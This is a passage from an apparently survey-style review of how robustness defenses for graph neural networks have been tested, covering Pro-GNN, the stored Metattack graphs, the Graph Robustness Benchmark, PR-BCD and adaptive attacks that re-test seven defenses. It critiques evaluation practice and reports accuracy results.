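Papers usually train each model ten times with different random seeds and report the mean accuracy with its standard deviation. With a stored graph and a fixed split, the runs differ only in the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the units that dropout switches off, so the standard deviation measures how much the accuracy depends on those choices.

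The error bar doesn't include variation from the choice of training papers, which is the same in every run, or from the attack. Metattack trains its surrogate from random starting weights, so a second attack with the same budget could choose different edges, and the defense's accuracy might be higher or lower. A result of 70% with a standard deviation of 1% means that retraining on this one graph gives similar accuracy each time, but it doesn't measure how far accuracy would fall on the worst graph within the budget.

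### How Pro-GNN works

Pro-GNN treats the graph it receives as damaged and learns a replacement while it trains the classifier. Let $A'$ be the attacked graph and $S$ the replacement, a symmetric matrix whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The method looks for the $S$ and the GCN weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\|A' - S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2 + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(S, X), y\big)$$

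The first term keeps the new graph close to the one received. $\|S\|_1$, the sum of the edge weights, favors a graph with few edges. $\|S\|_*$, the sum of the singular values, favors low rank, which GCN-SVD also relies on. The fourth term penalizes edges between nodes whose features $x_i$ and $x_j$ differ after each is scaled by its node's number of links $d$. GCN-Jaccard similarly removes links between papers with no common words. The last term is the classification error on the training nodes. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the relative importance of the terms.

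The algorithm starts with $S = A'$ and takes a gradient step on the differentiable terms. It then subtracts a small amount from every singular value, then from every entry, setting any negative results to zero. This gradually removes weak patterns and weak edges. Finally, it clips the entries to between 0 and 1, trains the GCN for a few steps on the new graph, and repeats.

The Pro-GNN team justified these terms with plots of graphs that Metattack had altered. The attack enlarged the singular values, raised the rank of the adjacency matrix and connected nodes with very different features. Removing the edges it had added lowered the rank faster than removing genuine ones. In a review from the same group, Jin and colleagues found that the rank for Cora rose from 2,192 to 2,321 after Metattack changed 25% of the edges. The team thus used Metattack's effects to guide Pro-GNN's design, then tested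 it mainly on graphs that Metattack had altered.

### The reported accuracies

The table shows test accuracy on Cora, in percent, at each Metattack rate, averaged over ten runs. GAT, the graph attention network, is an ordinary GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbor. Researchers often include it in comparisons of defenses. Pro-GNN-fs is Pro-GNN without the term that compares features.

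| Edges changed | GCN | GAT | RGCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN-fs | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 76.6 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| 10% | 70.4 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 71.5 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 69.8 | 66.8 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 59.6 | 59.9 | 59.3 | 65.7 | 58.9 | 68.8 | 73.3 |
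| 25% | 47.5 | 54.8 | 50.5 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 69.7 |

Pro-GNN's lead over the undefended GCN grew from about 6 points at the lowest rate to 22 at the highest. Its standard deviations were below 2 points throughout, so luck in training can't explain a gap of this size. The older defenses did much worse, and at a rate of 20%, RGCN and GCN-SVD were no better than the undefended GCN. The Pro-GNN team attributed GCN-SVD's decline to its original design, which was meant to defend against local attacks.

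The Pro-GNN paper also reports that a model that ignored all the links and classified papers from their words alone reached 62.1% accuracy on Cora. At the 25% rate, GAT, RGCN, GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD all scored lower than the model without links on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Pro-GNN beat that model on all three citation graphs, by 7.6 points on Cora, 5.2 on Citeseer and about 2.7 on Pubmed.

Much of Pro-GNN's advantage on heavily attacked Cora comes from a term that compares the features of linked papers. Without it, accuracy at the highest attack rate falls from 69.7% to 56.5%. The term works because Metattack tends to link papers with different words, and the stored graphs include no attack that avoids such links.

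The team also tested Pro-GNN on Nettack graphs and on graphs with random false edges added, up to the number of edges in the original graph. Pro-GNN did best in most of the Nettack tests and in all of the random ones. The team concluded that it could withstand various types of attack, a useful property because attackers "can adopt any kinds of attacks to fool the system". But of the three attacks tested, two used an undefended GCN as their surrogate and one chose edges at random. None searched for edges that would meet Pro-GNN's own criteria, so 69.7% is an upper bound on its robustness on Cora at a 25% budget.

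### Later papers with the same test

The sequence of Metattack rates soon became common in experiments. *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning* (2022) used rates from 0 to 25% in steps of five, with ten random seeds, and reported larger improvements over Pro-GNN at higher rates. *Adversarially Robust Neural Architecture Search for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) used the same range to test network designs found by computer search, retraining each one on the attacked graphs.

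*Elastic Graph Neural Networks* (2021) proposes a model that smooths predictions along links but tolerates large differences across some of them, so a false edge between two classes should do less harm. The paper describes its attacked graphs as the output of DeepRobust's Metattack code. Yet 39 of its 40 mean accuracies for GCN and GAT match those in the Pro-GNN paper to the decimal place, nearly always with the same standard deviation. Newly computed attacks would be unlikely to reproduce them so closely, so the comparison probably uses the stored graphs or figures copied from the Pro-GNN paper.

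If the graphs are the same, the results can be compared with those of the defenses. On Cora, the elastic model scored 82.2%, 78.8%, 77.2% and 70.5% at rates from 5% to 20%. Up to 15%, it was within one percentage point of Pro-GNN, although the paper explicitly did not present it as a defense. With the elastic part switched off, the model scored 81.0%, 76.3%, 72.2% and 67.7%. This version spreads predictions in the same way as APPNP, an ordinary GNN from 2018 with no protection against attacks, yet this version beat GCN-Jaccard, RGCN and GCN-SVD at all four rates.

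This result is as ambiguous as the Column Network's under Nettack. Spreading predictions in this way may make a model harder to attack, or the edges may transfer poorly from the GCN. Either would produce a high score on a stored graph.

*Graph Random Neural Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs* (2020) introduced GRAND, another early case. Its developers ran the public Metattack code themselves instead of using the stored graphs. During training, GRAND repeatedly blanks out the features of randomly chosen nodes, spreads the remaining features along the links for $K$ steps, and trains the model to give consistent predictions across the resulting versions. A larger $K$ lets information travel further, so a node depends less on its immediate neighbors.

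GRAND's accuracy under attack depended on $K$, and the best value varied with the perturbation rate. Its developers therefore searched over 5, 6, 7 and 8 separately for each rate, keeping the other settings fixed. The GCN and GAT in the comparison kept the same settings at every rate. The points on GRAND's accuracy curve may thus come from models with different depths, each chosen for a particular perturbation rate.

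A defender could legitimately tune $K$ on the validation nodes of the attacked graph without knowing how many edges were false. GRAND's developers used validation accuracy to choose settings on clean graphs, but they didn't specify the criterion for attacked ones. The Pro-GNN team was stricter and used the same settings for a given dataset at every perturbation rate, according to Gitpedia's *Pro GNN*, a copy of the repository's instructions.

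### Results that users could not reproduce

Users often got different results with stored graphs, although these should make experiments easy to repeat. One likely cause is a mismatch between the graph and the data split. DeepRobust draws a new random split unless the user fixes the seed or selects `prognn`. An example in its class reference loads Cora with neither setting, then loads a stored Metattack graph. If a user copies it, Metattack will not have used the labels of about nine in ten papers in the training set. The attack is then applied to a model it was not computed for, even if that model is an ordinary GCN.

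The Pro-GNN repository's default splits for Pubmed differ from those in the paper. According to the instructions, the GCN will therefore score around 85% unless the user adds a few lines to the training script. The paper reports 87.2% on the clean graph and between 75.5% and 83.1% on the attacked ones, so the wrong split could hide much of the attack's effect.

Other results were lower than the published ones. In *About Accuracy rate*, songshuhan (2022) reported accuracies for Cora with 25% of edges changed: 51% for Pro-GNN (published as 69.7%), 43% for the GCN (47.5%) and 55% for GCN-Jaccard (60.8%). Pro-GNN's lead over the GCN was 8 points instead of 22, and GCN-Jaccard beat Pro-GNN. After trying many seeds, songshuhan matched some of the published results but got only 75% for GCN-Jaccard on Pubmed, where the paper reports 83.7%. They asked for a seed that would give 83%, and the reply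 recommended tuning the similarity threshold instead, over six values between 0.01 and 0.1. Another user later described the same problem and got no answer in the thread.

In a separate discussion, someone got about 65% accuracy for the GCN on Pubmed at a 10% perturbation rate and about 50% at 20%, while the paper reports 81.2% and 77.4%. The reply pointed to scripts with the exact settings. One user noticed that some papers list 3,757 edges instead of 3,668 for the largest component of the clean Citeseer graph, and the Pro-GNN author who replied could not explain the difference.

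Users' reports are weak evidence because any user may have made a mistake, but two publications from the research group itself disagree by similar amounts. In their review, Jin and colleagues tested several of the same defenses under Metattack, with the same training, validation and test proportions, and averaged five runs. The table compares the accuracies on graphs with 25% of edges changed.

| Model | Cora, Pro-GNN paper | Cora, review | Citeseer, Pro-GNN paper | Citeseer, review |
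|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 47.5% | 38.4% | 56.9% | 44.3% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 60.8% | 64.6% | 59.9% | 72.5% |
| GCN-SVD | 52.1% | 45.9% | 57.2% | 45.3% |
| RGCN | 50.5% | 37.8% | 55.4% | 67.2% |

On Citeseer, GCN-Jaccard's advantage over the GCN is 3 points in the Pro-GNN paper and 28 in the review. RGCN scores lowest of the four models in the Pro-GNN paper but second highest in the review. The review doesn't explain these differences. A different attacked graph, split or settings could each contribute. The differences are several times larger than the standard deviations in the Pro-GNN paper, which range from 0.7 to 2.1 points for these entries.

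### Why researchers shared attacked graphs

Despite these problems, there were good reasons to reuse a stored graph. Metattack is slow, and a perturbation rate of 25% on Cora requires more than 1,200 rounds of training. Zhu and colleagues could not run it on Pubmed because it ran out of memory, and Jin and colleagues listed the amount of computation attacks require among the field's open problems. With the stored files, a research group without large computers could test a defense against an attack it could not run itself.

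Training defenses on the same file with the same split also removes one source of unfairness. If each group computed its own attack, a defense might look strong because its developers had run Metattack badly or happened to get a harmless set of edges. The stored graphs also correspond to a plausible attacker, the one Zügner and Günnemann assumed, who has no access to the victim's model.

DeepRobust also included code for running the attacks, so users were not limited to the stored files. The Pro-GNN repository had a command for generating a new Metattack graph at any perturbation rate. Researchers could have computed attacks for several splits and seeds to see how much the results varied.

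New perturbed graphs made with DeepRobust would still have come from an attack on an undefended model, because Li and colleagues list the GCN as the only supported network in the graph part of the library. The image part already included BPDA, a technique for attacking defenses that make gradients hard to obtain, but a researcher who wanted to attack Pro-GNN or GCN-SVD directly would have had to write the attack.

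In November 2021, a user named Gmrylbx raised this difficulty in the repository discussion, asking whether each model should serve as its own surrogate when researchers test its defense. At least six months later, the author replied, "I simply used GCN as the surrogate model", and added that all the defenses had used the same attacked graphs.

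## 2021: the Graph Robustness Benchmark standardizes the test

The stored graphs let researchers compare defenses on a few small networks under two attacks. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) wanted a broader common test, and they regarded DeepRobust as a toolkit rather than a benchmark. Their benchmark (GRB) comes mainly from Tsinghua University and consists of datasets, rules, code for attacks and defenses, and public leaderboards that rank both.

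The Graph Robustness Benchmark paper criticized earlier work on several grounds. Papers used different datasets, splits and budgets, so nobody could compare their results fairly. Most experiments used graphs with fewer than 10,000 nodes. Many papers defined the attacker vaguely or ignored what attackers and defenders can do in practice, and most tested their methods only on very basic models.

### The rules

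GRB has two scenarios. In graph modification, the attacker adds or deletes edges, up to a fixed share of all edges. In graph injection, the attacker leaves the existing graph alone and adds new nodes, with limits on the number of nodes, the links per node and the range of feature values. Zheng and colleagues considered injection more realistic. In a social network, an attacker needs access to an existing account to change its links, but almost anyone can open a new account.

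The injection scenario came from a competition at KDD Cup 2020, where participants attacked and defended a large academic graph. Defenders had the unlabeled test nodes during training, so they could memorize the genuine nodes and treat any others as injected. GRB therefore uses an inductive setting, training models without the validation and test nodes.

Both scenarios use evasion attacks, so the model trains on clean data. The attacker knows the whole graph and all labels except those of the test nodes, but doesn't know the model or its defense. The attacker may query the model a limited number of times. The defender knows the graph without the test nodes and may use any method, but doesn't know which edges or nodes the attacker will change or add.

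The evasion rule makes testing on GRB very different from testing on the stored Metattack graphs, since Metattack does most of its damage by corrupting training. Of GRB's twelve baseline attacks, seven modify edges and five inject nodes. Neither Metattack nor Nettack is among them, and Zheng and colleagues classed both as unable to scale to large graphs.

### Five graphs, with test nodes grouped by degree

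| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grb-cora | 2,680 | 5,148 | 302 | 7 |
| grb-citeseer | 3,191 | 4,172 | 768 | 6 |
| grb-flickr | 89,250 | 449,878 | 500 | 7 |
| grb-reddit | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 602 | 41 |
| grb-aminer | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 100 | 18 |

The two smallest graphs are about the size of those in earlier papers, while grb-aminer has more than 30 times as many nodes as Pubmed. The datasets also had very different feature values. In the original Flickr data they ran from about −0.9 to 270. An injected node with extreme values could therefore do far more damage on one graph than on another. To put the limits on a common scale, Zheng and colleagues standardized the features $F$ and compressed them into the range from −1 to 1:

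$$F' = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{F - \mathrm{mean}(F)}{\mathrm{std}(F)}\right)$$

The Graph Robustness Benchmark selects test nodes by degree, the number of links a node has. It leaves out the 5% of nodes with the lowest degrees, as too easy to attack, and the 5% with the highest, as too hard. It then divides the remaining nodes into three equal groups by degree and draws a test set from each, containing 10% of the graph's nodes. The low-degree set is called Easy because its nodes are easy to attack, and the other two are Medium and Hard. A fourth set, Full, combines all three. All nodes outside the test sets are used for training (60% of the graph) or validation (10%).

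The results on grb-aminer confirm that low-degree nodes are easier to attack. Under TDGIA, the strongest injection attack, an undefended GAT lost 17.5 percentage points of accuracy on the low-degree Easy set, 5.9 on Medium and 0.7 on Hard. The stored Nettack graphs from DeepRobust did not include such low-degree targets.

### A score weighted toward the strongest attacks

A defense that survives four weak attacks and fails under a strong one can still have a high average accuracy. GRB therefore ranks defenses by a weighted average. It sorts a defense's accuracies from lowest to highest, $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$, and computes

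$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/j^2}$$

The strongest attack thus has four times the weight of the second strongest and nine times the weight of the third.

The undefended GAT on grb-aminer shows how this works. On the Full set, it scored 56.63% under TDGIA, 63.58% under SPEIT, 66.14% under PGD, 66.15% under FGSM and 66.23% under RND, a baseline that injects nodes at random. Without any attack, it scored 68.02%. The published score counts this clean accuracy as a sixth result. The squares give

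$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{25} + \tfrac{1}{36} \approx 1.491$$

so the six weights are about 0.671, 0.168, 0.075, 0.042, 0.027 and 0.019. TDGIA contributes 37.97 points to the score, SPEIT 10.66, PGD 4.93, FGSM 2.77, RND 1.78 and the clean graph 1.27. They add up to 59.37, the figure on the leaderboard. The plain average of the same six accuracies is 64.46.

The weighted score is much closer than the plain average to the worst result, 56.63%, but is still 2.7 points above it. The worst result is already an upper bound on robustness, and averaging in weaker attacks loosens that bound. The benchmark's rankings are therefore more useful than its scores as estimates of robustness.

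GRB also repeats each attack ten times, which the stored graphs did not allow. Under TDGIA, the undefended GAT's accuracy had a reported error of 6.75 points, compared with 0.03 for the best defense. Some runs against GAT must have done far more damage than the average run.

### What the leaderboard showed

Zheng and colleagues included three defenses designed for graphs: RGCN, GCN-SVD (which they call GNN-SVD) and GNNGuard. They also included two general techniques that can be combined with any of the benchmark's models. Layer normalization rescales the values in each node's vector at the input and after every layer except the last, so that unusual values from a false neighbor have less effect. Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it trains. In the injection scenario, for example, the defender adds malicious nodes during training, and the model learns to classify the other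 nodes correctly despite them.

The table shows the ten highest-ranked models for grb-aminer under injection, with accuracies in percent on the Full test set. AT stands for adversarial training and LN for layer normalization. GIN, SGCN and TAGCN are other undefended GNNs.

| Model | No attack | RND | PGD | TDGIA | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT + AT | 67.93 | 67.72 | 68.01 | 67.69 | 67.73 |
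| RGCN + AT | 65.76 | 64.98 | 65.41 | 63.62 | 63.96 |
| SGCN + LN | 66.68 | 65.31 | 65.54 | 62.20 | 63.19 |
| RGCN | 65.85 | 64.45 | 65.05 | 61.99 | 62.80 |
| GCN + LN | 66.20 | 66.17 | 66.22 | 60.38 | 62.18 |
| GAT + LN | 68.47 | 67.54 | 66.49 | 59.69 | 61.58 |
| GIN + LN | 65.59 | 64.36 | 64.63 | 59.59 | 61.00 |
| TAGCN + LN | 64.91 | 64.33 | 64.82 | 59.06 | 60.54 |
| TAGCN + AT | 67.08 | 66.42 | 66.32 | 57.24 | 59.82 |
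| GAT | 68.02 | 66.23 | 66.14 | 56.63 | 59.37 |

Adversarial training raised GAT's accuracy under TDGIA by 11 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the clean graph. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the two general techniques outperform the earlier dedicated defenses. The table supports this for the best model, but less clearly overall. RGCN on its own ranks above four models that use layer normalization or adversarial training without a dedicated defense. It also ranks above the adversarially trained TAGCN, but only because TDGIA lowers that model's accuracy so much. On grb-citeseer, GNNGuard ranks above every model with layer normalization, according to the detailed results in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*.

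RGCN was also the only dedicated defense that could run on the large graphs. GCN-SVD and GNNGuard, as implemented there, need the full adjacency matrix, which has an entry for every pair of nodes. For grb-aminer, that matrix would take up about 1.7 terabytes at four bytes per entry. This memory requirement is a good reason not to deploy them on such a graph, but it is no evidence of how well they would resist an attack. Adversarial training also had an advantage in this test because it exposed the models to attacks of the same general kind.

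Among the undefended models, GAT and GIN generally did better under injection, while APPNP and SGCN, which spread information over longer distances, seemed more sensitive to it. A model that works like APPNP had done well on the Metattack graphs, but those came from poisoning attacks on edges, so the results don't contradict each other. Zheng and colleagues found that the rankings varied between datasets but changed little with the attacker's budget.

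PGD also did less damage than random injection for seven of the ten models, although PGD uses gradients to decide what to inject. Random injection lowered the average accuracy of all ten models from 66.65% to 65.75%, while PGD lowered it to 65.86% and FGSM to 65.87%. Ranking the models by their accuracy under TDGIA alone would give the same order as the leaderboard's weighted score, which combines five attacks.

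This is probably because PGD and FGSM computed their changes on a different model. Seven of GRB's twelve attacks need a surrogate, including every injection attack except the random one, and the appendix to *Graph Robustness Benchmark* specifies a plain GCN. The other five need no surrogate, but they don't take the defense into account either. The paper also lists a GAT with GNNGuard whose accuracy is the same with and without attack. Perhaps the filter excluded every injected node that could have changed the result.

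GRB fixed several problems with the stored graphs by using larger datasets, a shared protocol, several attacks, repeated runs and test nodes with few links. Its developers also publish the trained models and the generated attacks so others can reproduce the leaderboard. However, GRB still tests a new defense on changes designed to harm another model, as with the files in DeepRobust.

### The black-box rule and Kerckhoffs' principle

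Zheng and colleagues justified the black-box rule by arguing that in the most common real deployment, an organization has already trained its model and keeps the details secret, so an attacker has to work without them.

In the same rules, Zheng and colleagues appealed to Kerckhoffs' principle. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Zheng and colleagues similarly argued that it isn't reasonable to assume a graph defense can be kept completely secret, and that a general defense should keep some of its robustness when attackers know something about it.

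The Graph Robustness Benchmark reconciled the two positions by testing every attack against many defenses and every defense against many attacks. Attackers may guess what kind of model they face and train a surrogate to match, but they can't focus on a single defense. Both sides aim to do well against a wide range of opponents.

This tests whether a defense works against more than one attack. But Kerckhoffs' principle concerns an opponent who has studied the particular system in use, and testing against uninformed attackers, however many, can't replace testing against an informed one. An organization that deploys a defense also needs to know how well its own model resists an attack, regardless of how the same attack affects nine others.

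The scoring of attacks gives little reward for studying one defense. GRB ranks attacks by a similar weighted average, but the model that stays most accurate has the largest weight, and a lower score is better. Suppose an attack reduced the leading defense, the adversarially trained GAT, to 0% accuracy and matched PGD against the other models. Another model would then have the largest weight, and the attack would score 65.91 across the ten models above, slightly worse than TDGIA's 65.74. The GAT's score would fall from 67.73 to about 23 if the leaderboard included the attack. GRB's formula for defenses could therefore have exposed the weakness, but its rules don't let attackers know the defense, so they would have to find the weakness through the limited queries or by guessing.

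### The leaderboard since 2021

Zheng and colleagues planned to continuously update the leaderboards with new methods submitted through an online form. The available records suggest that work on the project has stopped. The code was last changed on 6 November 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, though the index has not updated its entry for the project since December 2024. In May 2024, the newest announcement on the project's GitHub page was from November 2021.

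The Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB) documentation was still online in June 2026, but it shows no recent additions to the leaderboards. Someone may have updated a leaderboard since, but there is no evidence of active maintenance in 2026.

### Attacking the defended model directly

A month before the GRB paper appeared, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) studied white-box attacks in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*. Unlike GRB, they assumed that the attacker knows the model, because a defender has full access to it and can look for the worst case before someone else finds it. They also concentrated on evasion, as GRB did.

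Their attack doesn't need a surrogate as long as the defended model is at least approximately differentiable. The attacker can then compute how a small change in each edge would affect the defended model's own predictions. An earlier method, PGD, gives every pair of nodes a probability of being flipped and adjusts these probabilities by following the gradient. This takes too much memory on a large graph. Even on Pubmed, an attack that uses the full matrix needs around 20 gigabytes.

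Geisler and colleagues reduced memory use by considering only part of the matrix at a time. Their attack, PR-BCD, begins with a random block of node pairs and raises the flip probabilities of the pairs whose flips do the most harm. It scales the probabilities back whenever the expected number of flips exceeds the budget $\Delta$. It then discards the unpromising pairs, replaces them with new random ones and repeats. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the block fixed, refines the probabilities and samples a graph within the budget. Memory use depends on the size of the block, not on the square of the number of nodes. On a graph of about 170,000 papers, training a model and attacking it took less than two minutes.

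They also changed what the attack tries to maximize. Many global attacks maximize cross-entropy, the usual training error, which continues to rise when a misclassified node becomes even more wrong. Such an attack can spend much of its budget on nodes that the model already gets wrong, without lowering accuracy. PR-BCD instead maximizes

$$\tanh\big(\max_{c \neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\big)$$

summarized over the nodes, where $z_c$ is a node's score for class $c$ and $c^*$ is its true class. The curve is steepest where the two scores are equal, so the attack concentrates on nodes close to changing class. The choice of objective can matter a great deal. In a greedy attack on a GCN on Pubmed, counting only the nodes that were still classified correctly made accuracy drop twice as far as cross-entropy did.

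Their defense, the Soft Median, changes how a node combines information from its neighbors. For each feature, it finds the median of the neighbors' values, then gives less weight to neighbors far from these medians. Without edge weights, the weights of the neighbors are

$$s = \mathrm{softmax}\left(-\frac{c}{T\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $c$ holds each neighbor's distance from the median, $d$ is the number of features, and the temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weight falls with distance. Suppose five neighbors have a single feature with values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 6.0, the last from a false neighbor. Their mean is 2.04. With $T = 0.2$, the false neighbor has almost no weight, and the Soft Median is about 1.07.

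An attacker has to control about half of a node's neighbors to move the Soft Median arbitrarily far. No estimator of this kind can do better, but a smaller shift may still change a prediction. Geisler and colleagues pointed out that this guarantee doesn't prove robustness and that their defense "can provide a false sense of robustness".

The full model, Soft-Median-GDC, also replaces the original edges with personalized PageRank weights. These bring in information from more nodes, including ones further away, so a few false edges should have less influence. Mujkanovic and colleagues say the version they tested keeps the 64 largest weights for each node.

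In the main comparison of global attacks, Geisler and colleagues still computed the edge changes on an ordinary GCN. When PR-BCD changed 10% of the edges of Cora ML, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 64.5% for the GCN and from 82.4% to 75.2% for Soft-Median-GDC. GCN-SVD scored 72.4%, GCN-Jaccard 66.7% and RGCN 66.4%. These are transfer results with the same bias as those in earlier papers. But they also attacked the defenses directly, and reported that the results supported both the robustness of their own defense and the importance of adapting the attack.

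For local attacks on very large graphs, they combined the Soft Median with PPRGo, a model that gathers information in a single step using PageRank weights. Here they attacked the defended model itself. On a graph with 111 million papers, the attacker could change a number of edges equal to a quarter of the target's edges. The attack succeeded against about 90% of targets without the Soft Median and about 30% with it. This is stronger evidence than a transfer result because the attack could respond to the defense.

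They also compared PR-BCD with SGA, a local attack that computes its changes on a simplified GNN called SGC. Both attacks had a budget of a quarter of each target's links. On the graph of 170,000 papers, SGA's changes misled SGC for 83% of the targets but an ordinary GCN for only 58%. PR-BCD, applied directly to each model, succeeded for 91% of the targets on SGC and 92% on the GCN. The GCN was therefore no harder to attack than SGC, although the changes transferred from SGC made it look much safer. On the small citation graphs the gap was often narrower, and it sometimes disappeared when the model was retrained on the altered graph.

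Even a direct attack can miss weaknesses if the defense's gradients are poor. The Soft Median calculates distances only for nodes that are already neighbors, so its gradients give an attacker no useful signal about many of the edges that could be added. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked Soft-Median-GDC in 2022, they extended the distance calculation to all nodes so that every possible new edge had a gradient the attack could use.

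## 2022: seven defenses re-tested with attacks that know the defense

Geisler and colleagues attacked defended models directly in 2021, but they focused mainly on their own defense and on evasion. Three of them, Simon Geisler, Aleksandar Bojchevski and Stephan Günnemann, then joined Felix Mujkanovic to attack the most-cited defenses. They presented the results in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

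### Choosing seven defenses from 49

Mujkanovic and colleagues collected 49 papers on robust GNNs from major conferences and journals and sorted them by approach. They took one defense, usually the most cited, from most categories, preferring defenses with public code. They chose all seven before running any experiments and published the results for each. Otherwise, readers might have suspected them of reporting only the defenses that broke.

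| Approach | Papers | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the graph before training | 7 | GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD |
| Learn a new graph during training | 4 | Pro-GNN |
| Train on attacked graphs or for certificates | 10 | none |
| Other changes to training | 10 | GRAND |
| Weight edges by a fixed rule | 5 | GNNGuard |
| Weight edges with a probabilistic model | 6 | RGCN |
| Combine neighbors with a robust average | 4 | Soft-Median-GDC |
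| Other architectures | 3 | none |

They left out adversarial training for several reasons. Under poisoning, the defender has only the altered graph, so training against further changes to it could reinforce the damage. An adaptive poisoning attack would also have to work back through every attack the defender simulates during training, which takes a lot of computation. Finally, they regarded adversarial training against edge changes as an unsolved problem that needed its own paper. They skipped the three "other architectures" because none was explicitly designed as a defense.

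The seven defenses are 14% of the 49, and thirteen of the papers belong to categories that the re-test doesn't cover. Mujkanovic and colleagues argued that their selection spans the whole range of techniques, and their results do show that the problem isn't limited to one technique. But they chose the defenses by popularity, not at random, so the average result for the seven is not an estimate for the other 42. A less-cited defense could be better or worse than the well-known one in its category.

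*Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023), by other researchers, calls almost all existing empirical defenses ineffective against adaptive attacks, a broader claim than tests of seven defenses can support. It names adversarial training as the only defense known to work, although its own results for that method are modest. In one test on Cora, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 73% to 76% but lowered clean accuracy from 84% to 73%.

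### Graphs, targets and budgets

The re-test used Cora ML and Citeseer, which are exactly the same size as the graphs DeepRobust distributes as Cora and Citeseer. Mujkanovic and colleagues repeated every experiment on five random splits with the same proportions as DeepRobust's single split, so their averages reflect some of the variation due to the choice of training papers.

They tested each defense against both global and local attacks, using poisoning and evasion for each. The global budgets went up to 15% of all edges, about 760 changes on Cora ML. For the local attacks, they drew 120 target papers per split: twenty each with one, two, three and five links, twenty with 8 to 10, and twenty with 15 to 25. The local budget was a share of the target's links, up to 200%. At 70%, an attacker could make seven changes to a paper with ten links. With budgets set this way, the defenses under attack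 misclassified about the same fraction of one-link papers as of five-link papers.

With a local budget of 200%, an attacker can delete all of a paper's links and add the same number of false ones, after which the paper may no longer belong to its old class. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examined this problem on synthetic graphs, where the experimenter knows how the classes depend on the links. In one setting, with a budget of the target's number of links plus two, 99.4% of targets had at least one permitted graph that changed their true class. A classifier that changes its prediction to match the new class is correct. An actual attack may not choose such a graph, and real citation networks may behave differently, but the result is a reason to rely more on the smaller local budgets.

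### The comparison with ordinary transfer attacks

To measure how much an adaptive attack adds, Mujkanovic and colleagues compared it with a non-adaptive one. They attacked an ordinary GCN with commonly used settings, then tested each defense on the altered graph, as earlier papers had done.

For local attacks they always used Nettack. For global attacks they ran several methods on the GCN. The fast gradient attack (FGA) computes a single gradient and flips the highest-ranked edges all at once. PGD adjusts flip probabilities over many steps. For poisoning they reused the graphs from these evasion attacks and also ran Metattack and a new method, Meta-PGD. Both differentiate through the training procedure. Metattack fixes one edge flip at a time, while Meta-PGD adjusts flip probabilities and so can reverse an early choice that turns out badly.

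At each global budget, they transferred to the defenses the attacked graph that had damaged the GCN most. Earlier papers had typically relied on a single attack, so this comparison was somewhat harder on the defenses. A weaker comparison would have made the adaptive attacks look better. For local attacks, Nettack was the usual choice, and the comparison was no stronger than before.

### Adapting the attack to the defense

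An adaptive attacker knows the defended model, its weights, its protective steps and the data. Mujkanovic and colleagues applied the same gradient methods to the defense itself. When part of a defense blocked the gradient or made it unstable, they replaced or removed that part while searching for an attack, then measured accuracy on the intact defense. They also tuned the attacks, because details could matter a lot. For example, Metattack often became weaker when its inner training used the Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient descent.

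For local evasion, the researchers added a greedy brute-force attack that needs no gradients. It tries every possible single change to the links of the target and its neighbors, keeps the most harmful one, and repeats. Because it queries the defended model at each step, it adapts to any defense automatically.

GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to break. It deletes edges between papers that share no words. Deleted edges have a gradient of zero, so the gradient attacks did not use them, even without modification. Nettack only had to be modified to skip such edges.

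GCN-SVD took around three days. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a rank-$r$ approximation $A_r$, which discards most of what Nettack adds. The gradient of this step is also very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore separated the attacker's changes, $\delta A$, from the clean graph $A$ and estimated how much of each change would survive:

$$(A + \delta A)_r \approx A_r + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}, \qquad P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^{\top}$$

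The vectors $v_k$ are the $r$ strongest patterns of the clean graph, and $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. $P_{jj}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change at paper $j$ the approximation keeps. These values add up to $r$, so with the re-test's rank of 50 and 2,485 papers, their average is 0.02, and the approximation removes nearly all of a typical false edge. But the strong patterns are concentrated on a few papers, mostly ones with many links, where $P_{jj}$ is much higher. An attacker who includes $W$ in the search will connect those papers. The estimate assumes that the added edges hardly change the strong patterns, which the researchers found roughly true in practice.

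The same weights improved the other attacks. Nettack added $\log W_{ij}$ to its score for an edge, and the brute-force attack ignored any edge with a weight below 0.2.

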